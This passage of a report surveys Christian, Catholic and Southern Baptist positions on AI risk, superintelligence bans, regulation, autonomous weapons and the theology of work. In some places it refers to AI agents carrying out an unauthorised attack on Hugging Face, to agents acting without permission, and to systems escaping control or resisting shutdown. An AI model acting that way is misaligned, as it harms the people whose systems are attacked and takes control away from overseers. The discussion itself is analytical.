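- Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that discovered caution just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. He still thought AI "potentially endangers much".
- John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, found talk of human extinction "overblown". He had little doubt that powerful agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people.
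- David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, saw hype both from companies selling a utopia and from media and politicians afraid of Armageddon, and wanted people to "tread carefully".
- Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who works on AI ethics, compared AI to the Tower of Babel but drew hope from the story, as a reminder that God's plans for humanity continue.

Wyatt believes AI could cause a catastrophe but not human extinction, which is probably the most common view among people who follow the subject without working in it. The difference matters less than it seems to for most decisions governments have to make now. The risk of an attack that disabled banks, hospitals and power stations would justify testing AI agents before release, whether or not anything worse could follow. The difference matters more for a prohibition, which is harder to justify if society could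 recover from the danger.

Merrifield's suspicion is partly fair, because a company that warns its product may be too powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. But a self-interested warning can be true, and Merrifield himself points out that people outside the companies, who have no share price to protect, had been urging caution for years. Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the superintelligence statement eleven months before the executives spoke.

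### Fast progress on tools

President Trump rejected the slowdown outright. Christian reported that he told the United Nations on 22 September that he would rebrand artificial intelligence as "superintelligence" and planned "to encourage it, not rein it in". Religious leaders who want rapid development tend to set a limit that Trump doesn't. Johnnie Moore wants developers to work quickly on powerful tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but to stop short of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute likewise presented the prohibition on superintelligence as an alternative to slowing AI down. By that description, Moore accepts the danger but opposes a general slowdown.

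Moore's position depends on being able to have the tools without the superintelligence. This is plainly possible for some tools, since a program that reads mammograms does not need to write software or negotiate a contract. It is doubtful for others, such as a system that could plan and run a whole research programme on Alzheimer's disease, which would need much of the general ability that makes superintelligence frightening. Companies also build general-purpose models partly because one model can serve thousands of uses. If the most valuable medical work turns out to need a system close to what the ban would prohibit, then "completely unnecessary" is too strong, and some patients who might have lived would die because of the ban. Moore could reply that the ban is still justified, but he would have to acknowledge this harm.

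Believers can be enthusiastic about AI without opposing efforts to slow it. *Logos-Like Machines* (Primeau, 2026), published in the conservative Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, makes "the Christian case for AI". Primeau expects AI to revolutionise society in expected and unexpected ways, and thinks it will start a serious conversation about human nature and destiny. A reader could agree with him and still want the revolution to take thirty years instead of three, for example to allow time for that conversation.

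Wyatt's diagnosis suggests another reason not to slow AI research. If the main danger is bad people with powerful agents, a government might do better to control who can use the agents. Such controls work only as long as the agents do what their users want. The July attack could be unauthorised even if nobody outside the swarm had bad intentions, and vetting the people who run agents helps less as agents act without permission more often.

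### Superintelligence as a false religion

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth "based upon a materialist worldview" in Evangelicals Now. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. If thought is only computation, a big enough computer should eventually out-think us. Watts reasons that Christians who reject that premise need not accept that superintelligence is inevitable.

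But superintelligence is usually defined by what a system can do, not by whether it has a mind. A Christian who believes that understanding belongs to an immaterial soul can still lose to a chess program. He could also lose his savings to a program that understood nothing, in his sense, but was better at fraud than any human criminal. Rejecting materialism might give him grounds to think that some tasks will always need a soul, but he would have to say which tasks, and then check whether machines already do them.

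Watts makes a stronger case when he doubts that superintelligence is inevitable. People can choose not to build it, as the signatories who want a prohibition must also believe. His practical arguments are weaker. He says that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, that robots need electricity while humans do not, and that rival factions of superintelligent robots would probably destroy one another. But today's cities depend on electricity for water, food and medicine, and the population was far smaller during the millennia when people lived without it. A war between superintelligent factions would also endanger the people living where it was fought.

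Other Christian writers apply the charge of false religion to technologists' hopes and don't address the forecast. In Christianity Today's newsletter *Moore to the Point* (2025), Russell Moore discussed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has spoken of uploading his mind to a computer to live forever. Asked whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." Moore likened this to Genesis 3, where the serpent tells Eve that she will not die and will be like God. *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, a column in the mainline Protestant magazine The Christian Century, describes the environment and workers as the new faith's sacrifices. *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026), in the conservative Patriot Post, objects that Christians don't need a theology from Silicon Valley because God has already given them his word.

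Russell Moore's two pieces show that someone can accuse technologists of wanting to become gods and still fear the AI they are building. He made that criticism in early 2025, and in September 2026 he thought that the technologists might be right about the danger. The two views are consistent because people who believe they are building a god are, if anything, less likely than others to stop when the tests go badly.

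### AI and the end times

Some preachers place AI within biblical prophecy. Higgins reported that Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached that AI wants to be God, began that sermon with the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson is 74, has preached for about fifty years and leads a congregation of around 150. He chose the subject because members kept asking him about it, and he says they have expressed more anxiety about AI than they ever have about wars or the economy.

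Chapter 13 of Revelation reminds some readers of AI. In it, a beast rules the earth, people worship an image of it that can speak, and nobody can buy or sell without its mark. Revelation describes a tyrant who uses a false god to control people, and the people are still there at the end to face judgment. Someone who fears this will probably worry more about surveillance, digital payments and rulers with too much power than about the danger that worries AI researchers, a misaligned system that escapes everyone's control. Either fear can lead people to support regulating AI companies, but fear of a tyrant may also lead them to distrust the regulators.

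Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people hear forecasts of doom, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". This is probably an accurate description of his congregation, but the reasoning is weak, because Revelation does not mention computers, and earlier readers were just as confident that the mark of the beast was the barcode. The prophecy can't help anyone estimate the risk if frightening forecasts confirm it and reassuring ones don't count against it.

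Reading AI as a sign of the end times does not justify doing nothing about its dangers. A pastor may be certain that the beast will come one day, but according to the Gospels nobody knows the day or the hour. He therefore cannot know that this decade's AI fulfils the prophecy, and he cannot use prophecy to tell his congregation that a safety law would be futile.

A related view is that AI is spiritually alive, or a channel for something that is. In The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025), Moore interviewed Kingsnorth, who wrote *Against the Machine*, about why AI feels "less like a tool and more like a presence", and whether communities of faith can resist it. Engineers can do little to reassure someone who holds this view. Even if they showed that a system always obeys its users, that person could still believe it was harming them spiritually.

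### Southern Baptists and the pace of development

Alabama Baptists took the opposite view of what AI is. At their state convention's meeting in Trussville on 17–18 November 2026, messengers adopted a resolution, "On artificial intelligence, human dignity and faithful stewardship". The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) reports that they made no changes to the text. The messengers affirmed that AI is a tool and, in a passage Yaffee quotes, "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty". They defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system whose content, predictions or decisions influence the real or virtual world.

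The resolution's passage on speed is new. In it, the messengers urge developers and elected leaders at every level to be transparent, wise and patient enough that AI development does not outpace people's ability to "understand, test, and govern" the systems. They urge this for the sake of the common good, truth and the dignity of human work. The Alabama Baptist's summary lists deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots among the resolution's warnings, but does not mention extinction.

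In earlier Southern Baptist documents, the concern was that the church would respond to AI too slowly. The signers of the 2019 evangelical statement wanted the church to engage with AI before it affected their communities, and they acknowledged risks "if used without wisdom and care" (quoted in Christianity Today, 2019). The national resolution of 2023 repeats the concern, with a promise to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies before they change churches (quoted in Alford, 2023). In Alabama's document, the concern is that developers will move too fast, and the risk comes from how quickly companies build AI as well as from how people use it.

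That is a real but limited change. "Understand, test, and govern" would make a reasonable standard for a law, and it resembles the demand for safety and control in the superintelligence statement. But the Alabama messengers name no test that a system must pass, and they do not ask anyone to stop if testing falls behind. They also speak only for one state's convention.

The national convention said nothing comparable in 2026. Before the June meeting in Orlando, *SBC resolutions committee releases topics for 2026 annual meeting* (Porter, 2026) included artificial intelligence among the subjects of the proposed resolutions. But neither the titles on the list nor the wording of the eleven resolutions in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) mentions it. The closest resolution, which Porter may have had in mind, is about the physically gathered church "in a Digital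 Age". It states that watching a service online does not count as going to church and that baptism and the Lord's Supper must take place in person.

*Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (Baptist Message, 2026) confirms that the messengers adopted these eleven resolutions. Southern Baptists had submitted more than forty, and the committee drew on eighteen of them (Roach, 2026, *Relevance of SBC resolutions endures, committee says at press conference*). Someone may have proposed a resolution on AI, but the messengers adopted none.

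The messengers met a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so this silence is not a judgment on the September warnings. Alford described the 2023 resolution as a guide for the convention's government lobbyists as well as for church leaders. Because of the silence, those lobbyists still have no national text that mentions the pace of AI development.

### Whether clergy can judge technical risk

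One objection to all of these positions is that neither theological training nor preaching experience equips a pastor to judge whether an AI system will resist being shut down. Several of the Christians who spoke to Evangelicals Now are scientists, which helps a little because they are used to weighing evidence and spotting hype. But the astrophysicist and the biophysicist among them are also outsiders to machine learning, and their disagreement suggests that a general scientific education does not settle the matter.

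Green would defer to those closest to the technology, as most people do with bridges and vaccines. Clergy can repeat an expert's warning without being able to derive it, but they need some way to choose between experts who disagree. A minister can ask the same questions as a senator or a judge about who gains if a claim is believed, whether the expert said the same thing before it was convenient, and whether people with opposite interests agree. The answers count in favour of the AI pioneers who signed in 2025 but leave the executives' motives unclear, as Merrifield says.

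The people who build a technology can estimate what it can do better than a pastor can, and those estimates deserve more weight. Their opinion that the benefits justify the risk does not, because anyone who thought the work was indefensible would probably have left or never joined. The Alabama messengers urged officials working to protect minors and vulnerable people to consult "pastors, parents, and theologians". That is sensible for a question such as how a chatbot affects a lonely fourteen-year-old, about whom a youth pastor may know more than an engineer does, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a safety test works.

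### Who may impose the risk

The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence usefully separate a factual question from a moral and political one. The signatories leave it to scientists to judge whether developers can build superintelligence safely, and to the public to decide whether anyone may build it. Clergy have no special standing on the factual question, but they have as much right as anyone to speak on the moral and political one.

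Answering the moral question does not require an exact answer to the factual one. Even if the Anthropic researcher's estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be about a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people. On average, that is equivalent to eight million deaths, roughly the population of New York City. A man may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to climb a mountain, but he may not carry a stranger's child up with him, however sure he is of his footing. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, makes the same complaint about AI developers, saying that none of them has been asking humanity whether this is acceptable.

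The size of the risk still matters, because some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Airlines, for example, don't ask a city's residents before flying over it. Religious leaders who call the danger of uncontrollable AI unacceptable rarely say how small it would have to be for them to accept it, and without a threshold developers can't know what to aim for. Wyatt and Johnnie Moore might agree on the principle and differ only because Wyatt thinks extinction is too unlikely to count.

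"Public buy-in" is also a rough substitute for consent. In a US poll that the institute published alongside its statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He apparently reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. Even if an honest count showed that most Americans favoured developing superintelligence, a farmer in Kenya would run the same risk without having been asked.

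## Catholic teaching on AI and its regulation

In six years, Catholic teaching on AI grew from a voluntary pledge, shared by a Vatican body and two technology companies, into an encyclical. Popes and Vatican offices now want binding rules for companies and armies, mainly because of what people might do with AI. They have paid much less attention to the risk that people could lose control of it.

### From the Rome Call to *Magnifica Humanitas*

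The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mostly on medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it too. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also agreed to encourage new regulation, especially of technologies such as facial recognition that put human rights at greater risk.

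The Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties. If a signatory's biased software denied someone a loan, that person could not sue under the Call, but could embarrass the company by quoting it. Pope Francis later went further in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, urging governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

The fullest doctrinal treatment of AI before the encyclical is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published in January 2025 with Francis's approval. Alexander Filipović's essay of the same name describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican authorities had been saying for several years. The Catholic magazine Commonweal pointed out that the press focused on the note's call for regulation, while much of the text is about what a human being is.

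Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the notice of its release on 25 May, points out that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. The three documents differ in authority. The Rome Call is a pledge that anyone can sign, Catholic or not, the 2025 note is the work of two offices, and the encyclical is the pope's own teaching.

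### Why a machine that outperforms people is not a person

Aquinas thought the image of God lies mainly in the mind. If he was right, a machine that reasons better than people seems to threaten humanity's special place, which is a problem for Catholics that Southern Baptists mostly avoid.

*Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". When engineers call a system intelligent, they mean that it performs certain tasks (paragraph 10). Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions, relationships with other people and the desire for truth (paragraphs 26 to 29). The document concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities "but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). Like the Southern Baptists, it holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and it applies this principle to the unborn and the unconscious (paragraph 34).

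No test score could refute this, because it is not a claim about test performance. *Antiqua et Nova* does make a claim about AI's abilities in paragraph 32, which says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" is prudent, but it leaves open what the Vatican would say if a system gave better moral advice than most priests, though presumably it would say that the system was still only producing the right words.

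The distinction is not much use for judging danger, which depends on what a system can do and not on whether it understands anything.

The same view of the person explains the Catholic objection to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Leo XIV (2026) criticizes transhumanism in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on "safeguarding the human person", and says in paragraph 15 that people have a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". The philosophical reason, given in the note, is that body and soul together form a single nature (paragraph 16), so a person cannot leave the body behind. On this view, copying a dying man's memories into a computer would make a record of him but would not keep him alive.

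The argument from the unity of body and soul is effective against mind uploading but much less so against modest enhancement. Paragraph 38 welcomes technology that remedies human ills, which would seem to cover a brain implant that lets a paralysed woman speak. The argument does not settle the harder question of whether a healthy student may use the same implant to pass an exam.

### What "never neutral" means

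Leo XIV writes that technology is "never neutral". The note had already denied that scientific and technical activity is neutral (paragraph 36), and the Southern Baptists' guide for churches also rejects the idea that technology is neutral. The opposing view, familiar from arguments about guns, is that the tool does nothing by itself, so the law should deal with whoever misuses it.

The Catholic reply concerns how products are designed. According to paragraph 41 of the note, products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them, and can reinforce unjust relationships of power. For example, one company might train a chatbot for teenagers to keep conversations going as long as possible, while another trains its chatbot to suggest calling a friend after half an hour. A lonely boy may use both in the same way but be affected differently. A law aimed only at misuse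 would miss this difference, because he misused neither chatbot.

If design carries moral weight, lawmakers have a reason to regulate developers as well as users. This is probably the most useful point in the Catholic documents for anyone drafting a bill, but it does not establish which designs to forbid, and it could apply equally to spreadsheets and door locks. Paragraphs 40 and 59 also describe AI as a tool that people can direct to good or bad ends, which sounds more like the view that technology is morally neutral. The two positions are compatible if a tool can lend itself to some uses more than others, as a slot machine does.

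### Concentrated power

Leo and the 2025 drafters both worry that AI gives too much power to too few companies. Paragraph 53 of the note contains the argument:

1. A handful of powerful companies control the main AI applications.
2. The data behind these systems are so vast that no individual can fully oversee them.
3. Without clear accountability, someone could use the systems for private gain or to steer public opinion.
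4. Companies with interests of their own therefore gain a subtle means of manipulating consciences and democratic politics.

Paragraph 64 also warns that the large AI companies might keep most of the value while the businesses that use AI gain little.

Step 3 can happen without anyone being wicked. A company that earns money from advertising may adjust its chatbot to recommend certain products, and a later owner may adjust it to recommend certain politicians. The public could not see either change.

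One way to spread power over AI is to let anyone download and modify the best models, but this would also help malicious people misuse AI, which is the drafters' most pressing fear (paragraph 102). Sharing a model that can design pathogens more widely would reduce any one company's power but increase the risk of a catastrophe. The drafters do not discuss this conflict. In paragraph 46, they want regulation to keep every legal entity answerable for how it uses AI and for the consequences. This suggests that a few companies could hold dangerous systems, provided that somebody outside can inspect and punish them.

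### Autonomous weapons and the call to disarm AI

The Vatican's most specific demand is about lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike a target without a person's direct involvement. *Antiqua et Nova* (paragraph 100) quotes Pope Francis, who asked governments to reconsider developing such weapons and to prohibit their use, and said that no machine "should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

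*Antiqua et Nova* gives a moral and a practical reason for opposing lethal autonomous weapons. The moral reason is that machines lack the capacity for moral judgment, so nobody exercises that judgment at the moment of killing. The practical reason is that remote and automatic weapons make war easier to start and its destruction harder to perceive, and may set off an arms race (paragraph 99). Someone who thinks machines would make fewer mistakes than frightened young soldiers could share the fear of an arms race and still reject the moral argument. A Catholic who accepts the moral argument would oppose the weapons even if they reduced civilian deaths, which is a real drawback of the position.

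In the encyclical, Leo XIV speaks of disarming AI. He uses the verb broadly. In his first week as pope, he asked journalists to disarm their words, meaning to rid them of prejudice and hatred. Disarming AI would similarly include keeping it out of weapons, but it would also require governments and companies to stop treating it as a means of defeating one another. In this sense, the phrase applies to a commercial race as much as to a military one. For example, a company that releases a model before finishing its tests because a rival is about to release one is behaving like a country in an arms race.

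A wider meaning is harder to write into law. Diplomats could negotiate a treaty that forbids weapons from choosing their own human targets, but they could hardly negotiate a ban on rivalry.

### Loss of control and extinction

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses risks that worry AI researchers. Paragraph 9 defines AGI, mentions superintelligence, and reports the fear that such possibilities "could one day eclipse the human person". Paragraph 45 says that as AI models become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish", which is close to an official Catholic statement of the loss-of-control problem.

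Many of those researchers would reject the same paragraph's claim that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Training can leave a system with goals that its developers never intended. The unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to explain if AI agents do only what people have assigned them.

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses extinction in paragraph 101, in the context of weapons. It reports that some researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could act in ways that threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and says this danger "demands serious attention". It reasons that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines that kill on a large scale. This reasoning does not apply very well to a system that starts as a research assistant and acquires money, computers and influence without using weapons.

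Paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, calls the risks from AI itself "theoretical" and misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern", because history is full of human atrocities. That history shows that misuse is likely, but it doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely, since it could not contain examples of systems that nobody had built yet. The ranking was a sensible guess when the note was published, but it looks less secure after an attack by AI agents whose users had not ordered it.

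Outside the opening chapter's survey of Catholic social teaching, Leo XIV mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction caused by AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He comes nearest in paragraphs 97, 98, 110 and 197. He may still think the danger is real, since a pope writing about human dignity may reasonably leave forecasts to others. But his silence affects how much weight Catholics should give the subject. The Second Vatican Council's test weighs a teaching by the type of document it appears in and how often it is repeated. Two Vatican offices gave the warning about extinction once, so it ranks well below the teaching on dignity.

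Catholics who want to prohibit superintelligence, as the papal adviser Paolo Benanti does, can still appeal to paragraph 103 of the note, which calls for firm opposition to any use of technology that "inherently" endangers people's lives or dignity. Because of the word "inherently", they would have to argue that superintelligence threatens life by its nature, and not only when someone builds it badly.

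### From the common good to regulation

Catholics define the common good as the social conditions that let people, as groups and as individuals, "reach their fulfillment more fully and more easily". The Vatican document includes this definition in paragraph 55. The common good includes clean air and being able to trust that a video of a politician is real. A market may not supply these because individual customers can't buy them for themselves.

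Catholic teaching makes public authorities responsible for the common good, which gives Catholics a fairly direct case for regulating AI. Some of the worst harms fall on people who never chose to deal with an AI company. A woman whose classmates make fake pornography of her, for example, has no contract with the developer and cannot take her business elsewhere, so the company has little financial reason to protect her unless the law provides one. Under this teaching, public authorities may not leave her protection to the company's conscience.

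*Antiqua et Nova* applies this reasoning to several harms. It calls for careful regulation of AI-generated falsehoods (paragraph 88) and for regulators to monitor excessive surveillance (paragraph 93). It also warns against letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour, because people can change (paragraph 94). For example, a parole board that relied on such an algorithm might misjudge a prisoner who had reformed, even if the algorithm's predictions were accurate for prisoners as a group.

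*US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (Stanley, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the encyclical as a call for "robust" regulation of AI. The encyclical also appeals for cooperation, which the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) emphasised when it announced its own response in *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A ten-point summary that the USCCB produced after the encyclical includes privacy, transparency, accountability and international cooperation. These points are much closer to the principles of the 2020 Rome Call than to a statute. Between 2020 and 2026, the list of values changed less than the view of how to uphold them, which by 2026 was that companies should not be left to do so voluntarily.

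Catholics who argue for regulation from the common good, like most advocates of regulation, show that a market may fail to protect people but not that government would do better. Whether it would depends on the officials and the rule. A law against fake pornography of real people is easy to understand and enforce, while a general duty to make AI serve human fulfilment would give a regulator almost unlimited discretion.

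### Whether subsidiarity favours state, national or international rules

Pope Pius XI gave the classic definition of subsidiarity in 1931, when he called it an injustice to give a larger body work that a smaller one can do for itself. The principle protects the smaller body's right to act only where that body is able to do the work. When a town cannot stop a river from flooding, subsidiarity gives the state or the nation a reason to help, although American conservatives often quote the principle in favour of small government.

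The drafters of *Antiqua et Nova* invoke the principle in paragraphs 42 and 110. They list users, families, civil society, companies, institutions, governments and international organisations, and want each to work at its "proper" level. They don't say which level is proper for which problem, so the principle has to be tried on cases:

| Problem | Lowest level that can probably manage it | Reason |
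| --- | --- | --- |
| A child who lets a chatbot do her homework | Family and school | They know the child and can change the rules next week |
| A data centre that strains the local water supply | County or state | Most of the harm is local |
| Chatbots that encourage self-harm | State, perhaps nation | States can pass and enforce laws, but companies sell the same product everywhere |
| A model that could help someone start a pandemic | Nation, with other nations | One state's failure endangers everyone |
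| Autonomous weapons | International | No army wants to give them up alone |

Subsidiarity therefore doesn't favour any one level of government for regulating AI as a whole. It does count against a federal moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them, because that would stop the work of legislatures that are handling the problem, however imperfectly.

Supporters of preemption could even make a subsidiarity argument for a strict national standard, since Texans cannot vote out the Californian legislators whose rules companies may end up following everywhere. Congress represents both states. The argument is sound for rules about how a company builds a model, which it cannot easily vary by state. It is weaker for rules about how a Texan school or employer uses the model, because Texas can write those without affecting anyone in California. A federal law that set minimum requirements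 and let states add rules on local uses would probably fit subsidiarity best.

Much also depends on whether "able" means able in theory or in practice. Congress has the power to regulate AI nationally, but it is stalled, and a power it doesn't use is no help to a parent whose child has been harmed. If "able" means able in practice, states may regulate AI until Congress acts, and would then have to give way on the matters that Congress handles well.

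John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that worldwide problems need a worldwide public authority, and that subsidiarity should limit this authority too, so that it does not replace national governments. Francis's proposal for a treaty on AI follows from this teaching. American Catholics who distrust the United Nations may dislike the proposal, but it has a basis in their own tradition.

The argument is again weakest on ability. An international body is the lowest level able to control a global danger only if it can inspect data centres in countries that may not want inspectors. If it can't, national governments might still have to do what they can separately.

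### What the US bishops have asked of Congress

The six committee chairmen who wrote to congressional leaders on 9 June 2025 introduced themselves in the letter, USCCB (2025), as "not technical experts, but pastors". Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that Congress was not then debating comprehensive AI regulation, which may explain why the chairmen covered so many subjects in so little detail. The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026) sets out their requests, apart from those on labour, roughly as follows:

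- **Children and families.** Congress should protect children online and act against pornography, including "virtual child pornography". Policies should also ensure that AI does not promote reproductive technologies and genetic manipulation that the Church considers immoral.
- **Truth and democracy.** AI systems must have human oversight and "well-defined accountability", partly because of deepfakes and political manipulation.
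- **Health, education and civic life.** The chairmen ask for thoughtful regulation, without which they expect AI to increase polarisation and inequality.
- **War.** Policies should make clear that human control over "any weapon system" is essential.
- **Energy and environment.** Congress should encourage more efficient AI searches and data centres, and responsible recycling of water and components.

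The bishops' request on weapons is broader than the Vatican's. The US Navy has long used ship-mounted guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The Vatican does not seem to have had these guns in mind, since they fire at missiles and not at people. A legislator would need to know what the bishops mean by human control. The Navy already complies if a commander only has to decide when to switch the gun on, but requiring someone to approve each shot would leave ships defenceless against fast missiles.

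Some of the other requests are easier to act on. Congress could outlaw AI-generated sexual images of children without deciding anything about AI in general. "Human oversight" is harder to act on because it could mean a trained doctor who reviews every diagnosis or a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day. The Tablet's summary does not mention a moratorium on state AI laws, although the House of Representatives had passed one the month before.

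The bishops' later lobbying has focused on children. In March 2026, Burns and Byrne (2026), in *USCCB Letter on the Kids Online Safety Act*, urged a House committee considering the bill to address online harms to children. The two bishops, who chaired the conference's committees on family life and communications, complained that algorithms often put "engagement over safety". Their evidence concerned social media and mental health, but the complaint applies equally to a chatbot whose developer wants people to keep talking to it.

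More than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol on 16 September 2026 to advocate for the Kids Online Safety Act. According to Scanlon (2026), in *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*, they also asked members of Congress for effective safety guardrails on AI. That week the bishops' conference set up a task force on AI, after its Administrative Committee met representatives of technology firms. Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, described the bishops' approach as engaging both the industry and lawmakers. The conference had put its doctrine committee in charge of AI in June, and the task force added people whose work was closer to politics and business.

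The task force's chairman is Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. He told the bishops' November meeting in Baltimore that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", as Stanley reported. Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026) adds that the task force has plans for Catholic education as well as public policy.

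At the same meeting the bishops changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also follow, to exclude companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". This lets them put pressure on companies without legislation. The effect will depend on which companies are judged to fail this standard. Nearly every large technology company makes some AI product that a bishop could object to, and a fund that excluded all of them would miss a large part of the American stock market.

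### Objections from the market, Silicon Valley and the White House

Catholics who favour free markets can cite John Paul II's encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (1991), which writers associated with the Acton Institute, a Michigan think tank that a Catholic priest helped to found, have long drawn on. In paragraph 48, John Paul criticised welfare states for taking over too much, multiplying public agencies and encouraging bureaucratic thinking. The same reasoning applies to AI, because officials know less than developers about a technology that changes every few months. Detailed rules may also entrench the largest companies, which can afford compliance departments, and worsen the concentration of power that the Vatican complains about.

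That last point is a serious problem for Catholic advocates of regulation, but it mostly counts against rules that apply equally to everyone. Congress could exempt small developers, or rely on liability, under which a company pays for harm but decides for itself how to write its software. John Paul also wrote in the same paragraph that the state may intervene when monopolies obstruct development. Free-market Catholics can fairly ask for restraint in regulation, but *Centesimus Annus* does not support an argument against all regulation.

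Some technologists object to moral supervision as such. In November 2025, Leo asked AI builders on X to cultivate moral discernment, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked him with a meme, which he later deleted. Andreessen had made the argument behind the joke in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), where he wrote that slowing AI causes deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

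Delay can lead to deaths, and Church documents would be more persuasive if they admitted this more often. But if delay is murder, so is requiring a company to test a heart drug for two years, since some patients who might have lived will die in the meantime. Most people still want the tests, because untested drugs kill people too. Most of the Vatican's requests also have little to do with medical progress. For example, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not delay a cancer treatment.

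The Trump administration objects to AI regulation on grounds of growth and national power. Vice President J. D. Vance, a Catholic, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Trump adds that the United States is in a race with China. If so, American restraint might only allow a government with less respect for human dignity to build the most powerful systems first.

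Leo's call to disarm AI is in part a reply to this, since each side in a race can cite the other as its reason for not stopping. The traditional solution is an agreement that both sides can verify. Until there is one, the administration can reasonably object to any rule that would seriously slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Its objection is much weaker for rules on deepfakes, surveillance or chatbots for children, which would do little to hurt the United States in a contest with China. Trump exempted child-protection laws from his order against state regulation, so the bishops have the least reason to quarrel with him over their main bill.

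## Religious arguments about work and automation

Many religious groups see automation as more than a loss of income because they believe God made people partly to work. On this view, workers who lost their jobs would still lose something even if the government replaced their whole salary. Religious writers disagree about what these workers would lose, and about whether only a paid job can provide it.

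### Eden and the Protestant idea of calling

The usual starting point is Genesis 2:15, where God puts the first man in the garden of Eden to tend it. In the next chapter, after the man disobeys, God curses the ground and tells him he will eat bread by the sweat of his face. Because the gardening came first, most Christian theologians conclude that God cursed the conditions of work, the thorns and the exhaustion, and not work itself. If work had begun with the curse, a machine that abolished work would lift a punishment, and Christians could welcome it as they welcome anaesthetics.

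Rogobete (2024), in *AI and the Future of Work*, borrows the theologian Darrell Cosden's definition of work as having "instrumental, relational, and ontological dimensions". That is, work gets people what they need, ties them to other people, and is part of what a human being is. A wage belongs to the instrumental dimension. Cosden also thinks the dimensions depend on one another, which suggests that a government can't pay for one and assume people will still have the other two.

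Protestants extended the idea of vocation, or calling, to ordinary jobs. In medieval Europe, it normally applied to priests, monks and nuns. Martin Luther argued in 1520 that a cobbler, a blacksmith and a farmer also have callings, and are as truly priests as any bishop, because each serves the others through his trade. This gave everyday work religious importance. An evangelical accountant who loses her job to software may feel that she has lost a task God gave her, even if she finds another job at the same salary.

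Luther's idea of vocation protects particular jobs less than it seems to, because a calling exists for the neighbour's benefit. If a clerk takes three weeks to settle a widow's insurance claim and software takes a minute, the software serves the widow better, and keeping the clerk in his job for the sake of his calling would reverse Luther's argument. The clerk has a reason to look for another way to be useful, but no claim to that particular job.

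Some writers defend even the dull parts of a job. Patheos' *The Dignity of the Work AI Is Supposed to Liberate Us From* reports the Catholic sociologist Anne Hendershott's answer to a writer who hopes AI will free people from drudgery. She argues that the dignity of labour lies in the parts he dismisses, and the Patheos blogger thinks Lutherans could agree. Her argument is persuasive about a nurse who washes a patient, since the patient may care a good deal that a person is doing it. It is much less persuasive about copying figures from one form to another, and hardly anyone thinks households lost dignity when washing machines replaced washing by hand.

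### What popes have asked of employers and states

In *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, Leo XIII argued that a worker's agreement to a wage does not make it fair. If labour were only personal, he wrote, a worker might be free to sell it for very little, but it is also necessary, because the poor have no other way to live (paragraph 44). A worker who accepts bad terms because nobody offers better ones is therefore "the victim of force and injustice" (paragraph 45).

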